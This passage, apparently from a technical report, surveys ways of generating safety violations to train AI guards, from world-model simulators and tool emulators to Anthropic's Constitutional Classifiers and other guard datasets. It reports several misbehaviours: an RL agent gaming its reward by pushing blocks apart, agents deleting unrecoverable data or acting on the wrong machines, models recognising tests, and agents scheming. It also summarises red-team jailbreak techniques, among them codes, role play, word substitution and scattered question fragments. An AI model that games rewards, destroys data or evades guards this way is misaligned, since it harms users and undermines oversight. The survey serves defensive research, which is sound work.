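If drivers cut in this way once in 100,000 opportunities but the simulated cars do it once in 10, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The weighted crash rate is correct on average, and Feng and colleagues reached it 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving would have. But the weights correct only for how often manoeuvres occur, not for simulated brakes that work too well or a manoeuvre missing from the traffic data.

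Newer simulators generate the scene itself. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces camera and laser-sensor data for rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. For learning a constraint, correctly predicting what happens if the car fails to brake matters more than rendering the elephant realistically. Experiments in games and robotics have tested such predictions directly.

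### Rating behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, in which people rate behaviour that exists only inside a world model. It starts by fitting a world model to recordings of the environment. The model gives each possible sequence of states and actions $\tau$ a probability $p(\tau)$. The program then searches for a sequence worth showing to a person:

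$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\ \big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big]$$

$J$ measures how informative a rating would be, and the second term keeps the sequence realistic. The sequence may be incomprehensible if $\lambda$ is zero, but if $\lambda$ is very large, the search finds only ordinary behaviour.

ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. The first favours sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and the second favours sequences unlike any that people have rated. The third favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, which exposes violations that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The fourth favours behaviour with a low predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger. A person rates the sequences, the program refits the reward model to the ratings, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. An agent acts in the real environment only after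 this cycle ends, using the world model to predict the results of its options and the reward model to choose between them.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with a program instead of a human rater. In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state and the agent never entered one, while agents trained with the other methods failed 75% of the time. However, the world model had learned from random movement, which could itself be unsafe.

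### The test with human explorers and raters

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced both the random movement and the simulated rater with people. The agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, it had to avoid touching two red blocks, because the distance between them set its reward.

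Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arenas while trying to avoid the danger. Their 15,000 recordings trained the world model. One contractor then spent ten hours rating short videos that the world model had generated, by drawing a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 videos came from random actions. Another 200 came from the program's search for behaviour with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

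The finished agent planned by trying 128 random action sequences in the world model, each 100 steps long. It carried out the first 50 steps of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then planned again.

In the cliff arena, this approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples but fell at least 900 times first. The ReQueST agent ate two on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half its attempts. In the arena with blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart to lock its reward at a high level and barely attempted the task.

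All of ReQueST's unsafe events during training were mistakes by the contractors, so more careful explorers could have brought the number close to zero. But that count excludes the tests of the resulting agents in the actual arena, which Rahtz and colleagues used to choose the reward model's settings. They acknowledge that nobody could run such tests where failures cause real harm. The world model was too inaccurate to replace these tests. Apples flickered in and out of view, long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours, and if no block was visible at the start, the model placed blocks at arbitrary spots.

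### How a model of safe behaviour can depict an accident

The main world model had learned from a few accidents, since the contractors sometimes fell or touched a block. To test whether these accidents were necessary, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with an unsafe event, trained a new world model, collected new ratings of its videos and fitted new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as the original ones.

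The likely reason is that the raters did not need to see a fall. They were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, and safe recordings include moments near the edge. This works only if the approach to the danger is visible. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant. They suggest recording dropped plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalizes to porcelain.

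Predictions that go past the approach to a violation and into the violation itself can be badly wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a world model of a small car whose training data did not include drives into one forbidden area. When the model predicted such a drive, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere in the image. A safety filter relying on that prediction would have let the car drive in.

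Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the same problem in a much larger model. They adapted a released video world model to their robot arm using only successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the real arm. For 65 of them, it predicted an outcome that looked more like a recorded success than a recorded failure. Their automatic measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. In a smaller test with 15 failing sequences, it counted 13 predictions as successes, while human raters counted 8.

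Xu and colleagues also give a short proof of why such training allows this. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action $\pi(x)$ in situation $x$. For any predictor $f(x,a)$ that takes the action into account, there is another,

$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x)),$$

that ignores the action and fits every recorded outcome equally well. The recordings therefore do not force a model to learn that a different action would end differently, although it may still learn this from related situations.

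The world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, yet it still generated realistic failures in which a robot stopped short of an object or drifted away after touching it. These examples show that the model can generate failures, but they don't measure how often it predicts failure for actions that really fail.

### Treating the model's uncertainty as danger

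A safety filter can also block an action because the world model has no reliable prediction for it. UNISafe, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters*, trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \hat f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H(\hat f_k)$$

Each $\hat f_k$ is one network's range of predicted outcomes, and $H$ measures how spread out a range is. If all the networks predict the same range, even a wide one, the two terms cancel and $u$ is zero. If each network predicts a narrow range around a different outcome, $u$ is large. UNISafe treats a large $u$ as a failure, just as the filter by Nakamura and colleagues treats spilled sweets, and also avoids states from which the robot could not escape a large $u$. It sets the threshold for a large $u$ by applying conformal prediction to held-out recordings of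 familiar behaviour.

In one test, the world model learned from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden area. The filter still recognised 95% of unsafe states and wrongly rejected only 7% of safe ones. But when the threshold was raised by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states.

This success only partly carried over to a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 attempts with each filter.

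| What the filter avoided | Block removed safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Failures like those in its training data | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar states, after training on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Both known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Uncertainty learned from successes alone was about as useful as labelled failures. Using both worked better than using either one, but one attempt in five still failed.

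The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to a driving task that made the car move 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The networks had all learned from the same drives, none of which included a slippery zone, so nothing made their predictions differ.

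Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction $\hat z$ with what the cameras then show. It uses recent errors to set a radius $q$ and judges the next action by the worst state within that distance of the prediction:

$$\bar V=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z)$$

The researchers tested the new filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded attempts under each filter. When camera images arrived two-thirds of a second late, the new filter rescued twice as many of the failing attempts as the best competing filter. In a simulated task, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter after the researchers disturbed the world model, but UNISafe often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar.

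The new filter reacts only after the world model has made an error, which is too late if the first wrong prediction leads to an accident. Its mathematical guarantee is also weak and doesn't limit the number of accidents. With the settings used for the real arm, it ensures that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius at no more than about 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as runs get longer.

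This kind of caution adds to the false alarms that filters already raise when a safe scene and an unsafe one look the same in the world model's compressed representation. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three designs and finds that the filter with a separate safety encoder rejects the fewest safe actions.

### Turning successes into failures

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the optimism itself. Their method, CureWM, takes a recorded success and changes the robot's actions from a chosen moment, for instance by loosening its grip or tilting its wrist. It varies the size of the change, because a slight tilt may do no harm while a large one drops the cup. The robot or a simulator then carries out every altered sequence, so each label reflects the actual outcome rather than the expected one. The world model trains on the resulting failures and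 successes along with its original data.

In one simulated set of tasks, the model had given 80% of failing sequences a high predicted value. CureWM reduced this to 30%, though the average over four training runs was 38%. The share of successful sequences that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. On the real arm, the number of failures that looked like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

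Failures that start like successes seem especially informative. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 altered demonstrations that had failed and another on 140 ordinary failures by the robot's own controller. The gap in predicted value between successful and failing actions was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. However, the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, and the first model had an advantage because the test cases were also altered demonstrations.

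Low optimism alone can be misleading. On a set of longer tasks, the repaired model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successes.

CureWM needs somebody to carry out the failures it trains on. The real arm had to mishandle a cup 90 times, so for graver violations the method would need a simulator or a cheap stand-in.

Once a world model can represent failures, a program can search for them. Video models turn random noise into a predicted future, and different noise gives a different future. *StressDream* (2026) adjusts the noise in ten small steps to find the least safe future that is still plausible. In tests with a simulated car, it found possible failures that ordinary predictions missed, and it rarely flagged drives that could not fail. Its world model was trained on 4,000 random drives, so the tests do not show that the search would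 work on a model trained only on safe drives.

### Language models that imitate software tools

To simulate violations by an AI agent that handles files, payments or email, researchers need to simulate the software it uses. In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, in which a language model reads each command and makes up the tool's reply, so nobody has to connect a real bank account or write a working imitation of one. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that ToolEmu's 144 test cases cover 311 tools. For that paper, researchers ran several agents on the cases and collected 934 sessions. An automatic judge marked 524 of them as risky.

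ToolEmu also has an adversarial mode, which *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes as setting up situations likely to make an agent fail. *SafeAgent* (2025) uses a similar pair of simulators. One imitates ordinary tool replies, while the other receives a description of the risk and might, for example, put confidential data into a file that the agent is about to open.

Some failures in an emulator could not happen in reality. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 31.2% for ToolEmu, meaning that human reviewers did not accept that share of its reported failures as realistic. A developer who used all the reported failures as violation examples would therefore train the AI partly on unrealistic ones. The same survey finds that benchmarks with more realistic environments report more unsafe behaviour than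 less realistic ones testing similar risks, so emulators may also miss real failures.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied where language models go wrong when they imitate software. They gave seven models, with extended reasoning switched off, the complete state of a software system, a command and the code that the command would run. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers checked these predictions by running the code.

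The models got the stored data right at least 99% of the time when a command changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for a single change and at most 4% for five. Some of these errors would not affect a safety judgement, since a wrong timestamp counts as much of an error as a missing deletion.

In cases with three or more changes where the data came out wrong, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply at least half the time. When the reply is right, neither an agent nor a person reading the transcript can tell that the data is wrong. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for this task. It slightly outperformed all seven overall, but its accuracy also fell to almost zero at five changes.

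### Comparing simulated agents with real ones

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic method that OpenAI uses before it releases a model. OpenAI takes a real session with an earlier model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and lets the new model continue. For coding agents, a second language model supplies the tools' replies, with much more help than ToolEmu provides. The second model can consult the original session, a collection of past commands and replies, and read-only versions of network services. It also has a copy of the code from the time of the session, where it can run many commands instead of predicting their results.

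OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge model was given a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions in the simulator, the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use.

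This is much stronger evidence than realistic-looking transcripts, but it mainly concerns ordinary work. Serious violations are so rare that the simulator could get every one of them wrong without affecting the judge's overall score. The sample also came only from sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code.

A small mismatch between the simulated and real environments can distort a forecast. In a separate study of ChatGPT conversations in the same paper, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their largest errors to such mismatches, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

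Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it correctly flagged at least 98.9% of sessions from each traditional test suite and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Simulations that started from real conversations were much harder to distinguish from real use. But like any random sample, they will probably miss the rarest failures.

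### Simulating a deletion that nobody can undo

An emulator can quickly produce varied scenarios for the agent that must never destroy unrecoverable data. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* includes a ToolEmu session in which a user's disk is nearly full and an agent frees up space by deleting files without checking whether they matter. A developer could generate thousands of variations on that request without deleting any real files.

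Emulators are also weakest at simulating deletions. Suppose a command removes a storage volume that holds a database and three backups. A correct emulator has to record the loss of the volume, the database and all three backups. If it returns "volume deleted" but leaves the backups in its records, an unrecoverable deletion looks recoverable. The developer would then label a violation as permitted and train the constraint to allow it.

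The approach that worked in the cliff arena doesn't help much either. As with the porcelain cup, the data are intact until they are lost, so a rater would have to judge the command itself and know where the backups are.

A disposable copy of the real servers, filled with invented data, is slower to build but gives more reliable labels. After each run, a program can try to restore the deleted data and label the deletion as permitted if the restore works and forbidden if it fails. Engineers don't have to decide in advance which commands are reversible, but they do have to copy the storage arrangement correctly. If PocketOS had built such a copy but put the backups on a separate volume, unlike in its real system, the restore would have succeeded, and the deletion that wiped out its live database would have been labeled as permitted.

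## Violations written by language models from stated rules

A guard classifier for a chatbot reads only text, so a language model can write its training examples directly. A made-up request for forbidden help breaks the rule just as a real one would, and the language model doesn't have to predict what an action would do, which a simulator must do and can get wrong. To decide what the model should write, developers start from a *constitution*, here a list of forbidden and permitted categories in ordinary language, and generate examples for each category.

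### From a list of rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used this method to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same steps could work for the server agent's rule against unrecoverable deletions.

People first write categories of forbidden and permitted behavior. For the server agent, these might include deleting the only copy of a customer's records (forbidden) and clearing temporary files (permitted). A *helpful-only model*, a language model not trained to refuse harmful requests, then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Even this model sometimes refuses, so a second model removes the refusals. Otherwise some refusals would be labeled "harmful answer", and the classifier would learn to block them.

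Next, software varies the examples while keeping their meaning. It translates and paraphrases them, changes the chatbot's instructions, and applies known jailbreak disguises, sometimes several at once. For the first version, the helpful-only model also read descriptions of known attack techniques and wrote new attacks. Anthropic dropped this step from a later version because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels unreliable. The last part of the data is a set of ordinary requests and answers, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than its users.

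These examples train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request, and also blocks attempts to agree on a code for the reply. The output classifier reads the answer while the chatbot is still producing it, so it has to judge an answer before seeing the end. Suppose an answer consists of tokens (words or parts of words) $t_1,\dots,t_T$, and its label $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful. Training minimises

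$$\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal L_{\text{label}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The first term, with weight $\lambda$, maintains the classifier's ability to predict ordinary text. The second compares the label with the classifier's estimate after every token. During use, the classifier stops the answer as soon as its estimate passes a threshold. In a check of 10,000 answers to attacks, 117 revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped them.

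### What the permitted categories contribute

A list of permitted categories helped classifiers detect attacks even when plenty of ordinary text was available. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples generated from the list, keeping the pool of ordinary requests in both cases. Including the generated examples improved the detection of attacks by over 40%.

Examples of permitted content help a classifier catch violations because developers set its blocking threshold by how many false alarms they can accept. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, developers have to raise the threshold until the school chemistry gets through, which also lets many attacks through.

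The permitted list for a chemical weapons classifier had three parts: harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. The third part was permitted because the classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons content, and other safeguards were meant to catch requests such as help with a bank robbery. Leaving out any of the three parts made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. Larger classifiers and more training data improved detection, and varying the examples in more ways generally helped too.

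### People against the first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and the more often quoted figure of over 3,000 is the low end of the uncertainty range. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and none contained more than five answers in full detail.

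The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test mainly shows that an extremely cautious classifier is hard to beat.

Many of the attacks were also weak. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a helpful-only model with no classifiers gave a sufficiently detailed answer only 16% of the time, probably because people had altered their questions so much to get past the safeguards. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, for example with answers that gained points by being very long.

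Anthropic then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone, with a much longer permitted list. The guarded model refused over 95% of attacks that used disguises absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The refusal rate for ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

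These attacks used new styles, but all of them sought answers to ten questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, on a topic the constitution covered. Sharma and colleagues also set the thresholds to catch as many of the attacks in their own dataset as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. The 95% is good evidence about disguised versions of requests that the rule-writers had anticipated, but little evidence about other requests.

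Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public test in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The successful methods included codes, role play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. Unlike real attackers, participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week. The page also reports that refusals rose by 0.38 points, which was not statistically significant.

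Before the public results came out, the software developer Simon Willison objected to making a universal jailbreak the goal. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The results partly support him, because all 339 people got past the first question. Anthropic says it used the stricter standard because an amateur building a weapon would need many correct answers in a row. This makes sense for weapons, but a server agent could destroy a company's data if its guard missed just one forbidden deletion, so partial successes matter for a rule like that.

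### Reading the request and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced further failures to how the two classifiers divided the work. The output classifier checked answers without the requests that led to them. An attacker could ask the chatbot to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Other attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long, innocuous text for the chatbot to reassemble. Generating more examples of harmful answers would not have stopped the first kind of attack, because the evidence that the answer is harmful is in the request.

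Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the request. To save compute, it then added a simpler first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones on. In the final design, this first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity.

Training the probe raised a problem that affects any record with a single label. A harmful answer may begin with the same sentences as a harmless one, so training on every token would push the probe towards a 50% estimate on an opening that is perfectly innocent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token $t$ by

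$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. An opening with a low score gets almost no weight, so the probe can treat it as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight.

Paid attackers tested each design on eight questions. An attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. This partly addresses Willison's objection.

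| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

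Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Its refusal rate was measured over a month of real traffic, while it ran in the background without blocking anything. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest design. Even the gap between the first two rows could be luck. If those designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The tests also used different chatbots, and later ones used different questions and payments. The mechanism is a stronger reason to read both sides of an exchange, since a classifier that is given only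 the output cannot decode a substitution set up in the request.

Published figures for this work differ because they describe different designs. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* for the ICLR 2026 conference gives a refusal rate of 0.036% for the two exchange classifiers in sequence. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, whose classifiers had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design with newer models, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from the new architecture.

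### Permitted cases close to the line

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future classifiers could learn from generated examples aimed at the line between allowed and forbidden content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier from the company Astroware AI that uses such examples. Its dataset contains 1,259,451 records generated from a constitution with 2,940 subcategories. Violations make up 35.0% of the records and ordinary harmless requests 17.2%. The remaining 47.9% are harmless requests close to a particular violation.

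Many violations written by language models come in pairs. For each forbidden subcategory, a model writes a violation and a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for help with arson and a fire investigator's question about evidence might both mention accelerants and burn patterns. If both are in the training data, the classifier can't separate them by the word "accelerant". The harmless counterpart takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or medicine, and must contain no usable instructions.

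Harmful and harmless examples need to match in style as well as vocabulary. If only violations used role play, a classifier could learn that role play is forbidden, so the developers apply each disguise to both harmful and harmless requests. They learned to do this from an early version, in which they had translated only the harmful requests. That classifier treated non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

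Translating both sides reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a multilingual test of the smaller of two models, the false-alarm rate was 22% for English, 69% for Indic languages and 63% for Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute the higher rates to thin coverage and point out that violations made up only 29% to 30% of the training records in those two groups, compared with 45% in English. The lower share of violations cannot be the whole explanation, because it was only 25% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, whose false-alarm rate was about the same as for English.

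The smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open model. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. HaloGuard missed 9.5% of violations and wrongly flagged 4.3% of permitted requests, with far fewer parameters than most of its competitors.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the boundary examples, since the developers report no version trained without them. Two of the largest gains were on the ToxicChat and WildGuardTest benchmarks. The generator had imitated the style of prompts from the training portions of both collections, so familiarity with that style may explain part of the improvement.

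The developers also argue that the true miss rate is about 3.1%, because many of the apparent misses were harmless requests that the benchmarks had mislabelled as harmful. Some of their examples are convincing, such as a request for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you". But they judged the cases by HaloGuard's own constitution, and they reviewed only those where HaloGuard disagreed with a benchmark, so they could not have found labelling errors that counted in its favour.

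### Inserting violations into records of harmless work

A guard for agents has to judge long records of commands and replies, where a violation may depend on something that happened dozens of steps earlier. Guards trained on chat do badly at this. On ATBench-Pro, a collection of 1,000 generated agent records averaging 49 tool calls each, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe records.

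One way to produce such records is to invent them completely. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a system that picks a source of risk, a type of failure and a consequence at random, then generates a matching task and full record, drawing on more than 10,000 tools. Picking from a list ensures that rare combinations appear. However, its successor, *AgentDoG2* (2026), warns that long records written from scratch easily become unrealistic.

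The alternative is to start with harmless activity and add a violation. Huang and colleagues introduced an early system that does this, AuraGen, in 2025. According to *DRAFT* (2026), it generates a harmless record, inserts a risk of a chosen type and difficulty, and uses a reward model to discard poor results. *StepGuard* (2026) points out that AuraGen labels whole plans rather than single steps, so a guard trained on its records does not learn which action was the violation.

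*AgentDoG2* starts from real records instead of generated ones. A language model interrupts each record at a point it chooses and inserts a risk, such as a new tool reply or user message. Other models then write four continuations, one unsafe and three safe. In a record of a server clean-up, for example, the inserted reply might show that the only backups are on the volume the agent is about to delete. In the unsafe continuation, the agent deletes the volume anyway. In one safe continuation, it refuses or asks for help. In another, it copies the backups elsewhere before finishing the job. In the third, it ignores the new information and carries on with other routine work.

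All four continuations in a group share the same beginning and the same danger, so a guard has to learn from what the agent did next. A checking model looks for inconsistencies and sends faulty sections back for repair. The system keeps a group if the unsafe continuation and at least one safe one pass.

The resulting guards were more accurate on ATBench-Pro than the previous generation at all five model sizes, by 5.5 to 25.3 percentage points. But the same generation system produced ATBench-Pro, using different source records. On R-Judge, an older benchmark from other researchers, three of the five new guards were less accurate than their predecessors, by up to 8.5 points. The training method and the list of risks had also changed, so neither result isolates the effect of using real records. GLM-5.3, a general model not trained specifically for the task, scored 83.4% on ATBench-Pro, higher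 than any of the guards.

*MobileGrail* (2026) describes boundary examples for agents that operate mobile phones. An agent carries out a planned attack in a test environment, which records the effect of every action. The record counts as unsafe only if one of those effects goes beyond what the user authorised, and the label marks the step where this happened. Each unsafe record is paired with a harmless one. In some pairs, the agent performs the same operation in the harmless record, but at the user's request.

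Pairs like these address the incident at OpenAI in which an agent acted on the wrong virtual machines. A guard trained on two versions of such a record, one with permission to act on the machine and one without, would have to compare the command with the user's instructions. Because the actions are actually run, the labels also avoid the errors language models make when predicting what a command will change.

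### What the generator cannot supply

A longer list of categories forces a generator to cover more kinds of violation. HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories ensure broader coverage than the dozen or so in most open classifiers, but counting the examples in each can't reveal a subcategory missing from the list. If the constitution for a server agent forbids deleting a database that has no backup, the generator can write ten thousand versions of that mistake without ever producing a deletion like the one at PocketOS, where backups existed but were on the same volume as the data. A language model might include such a case unprompted, but the developer can't count on this, and a test set generated from the same constitution would probably omit it too.

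Once somebody notices an omission, the developer can repair it more quickly than by collecting examples by hand. The developer adds a line to the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. Sharma and colleagues used the same process to add permitted categories that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked.

Generating examples also requires knowledge of the facts that separate a violation from a permitted case. For HaloGuard, models proposed real laws, court cases and datasets as the basis for harmless examples. About 3% of the citations contained errors, which a search-based check then corrected. Specialist subjects are also harder for the classifier. Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam but 26% from GPQA, a set written to challenge experts. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

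Some facts are not in any model's training data. For example, no public text describes where a particular company keeps its backups, so a generator has to invent a storage layout and label the deletion based on it. These examples may be enough to teach a guard to check where the backups are, but they can't teach it where that company keeps them. Classified facts need a different approach.

Developers usually have another language model check the labels, which is partly circular. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors trained on generated records of *scheming*, in which an agent secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. It notes that filtering these records is very similar to the monitoring task itself. A model that can filter them reliably could also do the monitoring, so training a new classifier mainly saves money. If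 the model is unreliable, its mistakes end up in the training data.

HaloGuard's developers had a model check whether translated violations kept their harmful meaning. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 out of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate, so they switched the check off for Amharic and several other African languages. Another problem arose when a model replied in Swahili that it would not translate a request. The filter recognised only English refusals, so the reply entered the dataset as a harmless example.

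Generated text is also tidier than what real users write. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes typical generated prompts as too clean, with uniform grammar and unusually explicit requests, and reports that they tend to be longer than requested. Translation makes the text even tidier, because models turn slang into formal prose. Its developers respond by giving the generator real prompts to imitate and by asking for shorter prompts than they want. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes using 74 open models as generators, which should at least keep any one model's patterns from dominating. For their own classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding training data that looks more like real traffic.

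The untidiness of real violations is the hardest to imitate, because there are so few real violations to compare with. In *AgentDoG2*'s records, the harmless beginning comes from a real session, including its detours and odd file names. Everything after the inserted risk is generated, including the violation that the guard is supposed to recognise.

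## When the examples are secret or illegal to hold

Developers who use a language model to write examples of violations must be free to create them, store them and judge whether they are realistic. For nuclear weapons design and child sexual abuse material, the law can prevent this even when the examples are invented. Developers then have to rely on descriptions from people who are allowed to see the real material, or on lawful material that resembles part of it.

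### Invented nuclear secrets can still be secret

Most official secrets become secret when a government classifies them. But Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear weapons information counts as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who works it out or how. Anyone who passes it on with reason to believe that others will use it to injure the United States can go to prison.

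In 1979 the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together, and a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing it. The government dropped the case after similar details appeared elsewhere, so no appeal court ruled on the argument. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, had designed a bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work.

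These cases are a problem for developers who would use a helpful-only model to write forbidden answers. If the model got a weapons question right, its answer might be restricted, and the developer's staff might have no right to pass it to the colleague training the classifier. The developer could argue that it is building a safeguard and has no reason to expect harm, but Zhang and Henderson warn that the judge in 1979 seemed to take the publisher's "reason to believe" for granted once the information looked dangerous. If the model got the question wrong, the answer would be a poor example of a violation. Staff without security clearance could not tell whether an answer was right.

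### A list of warning signs that can cross the barrier

A question can show that someone is looking for a secret without containing the secret. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, relied on this to develop a guard classifier for nuclear conversations, announced in August 2025.

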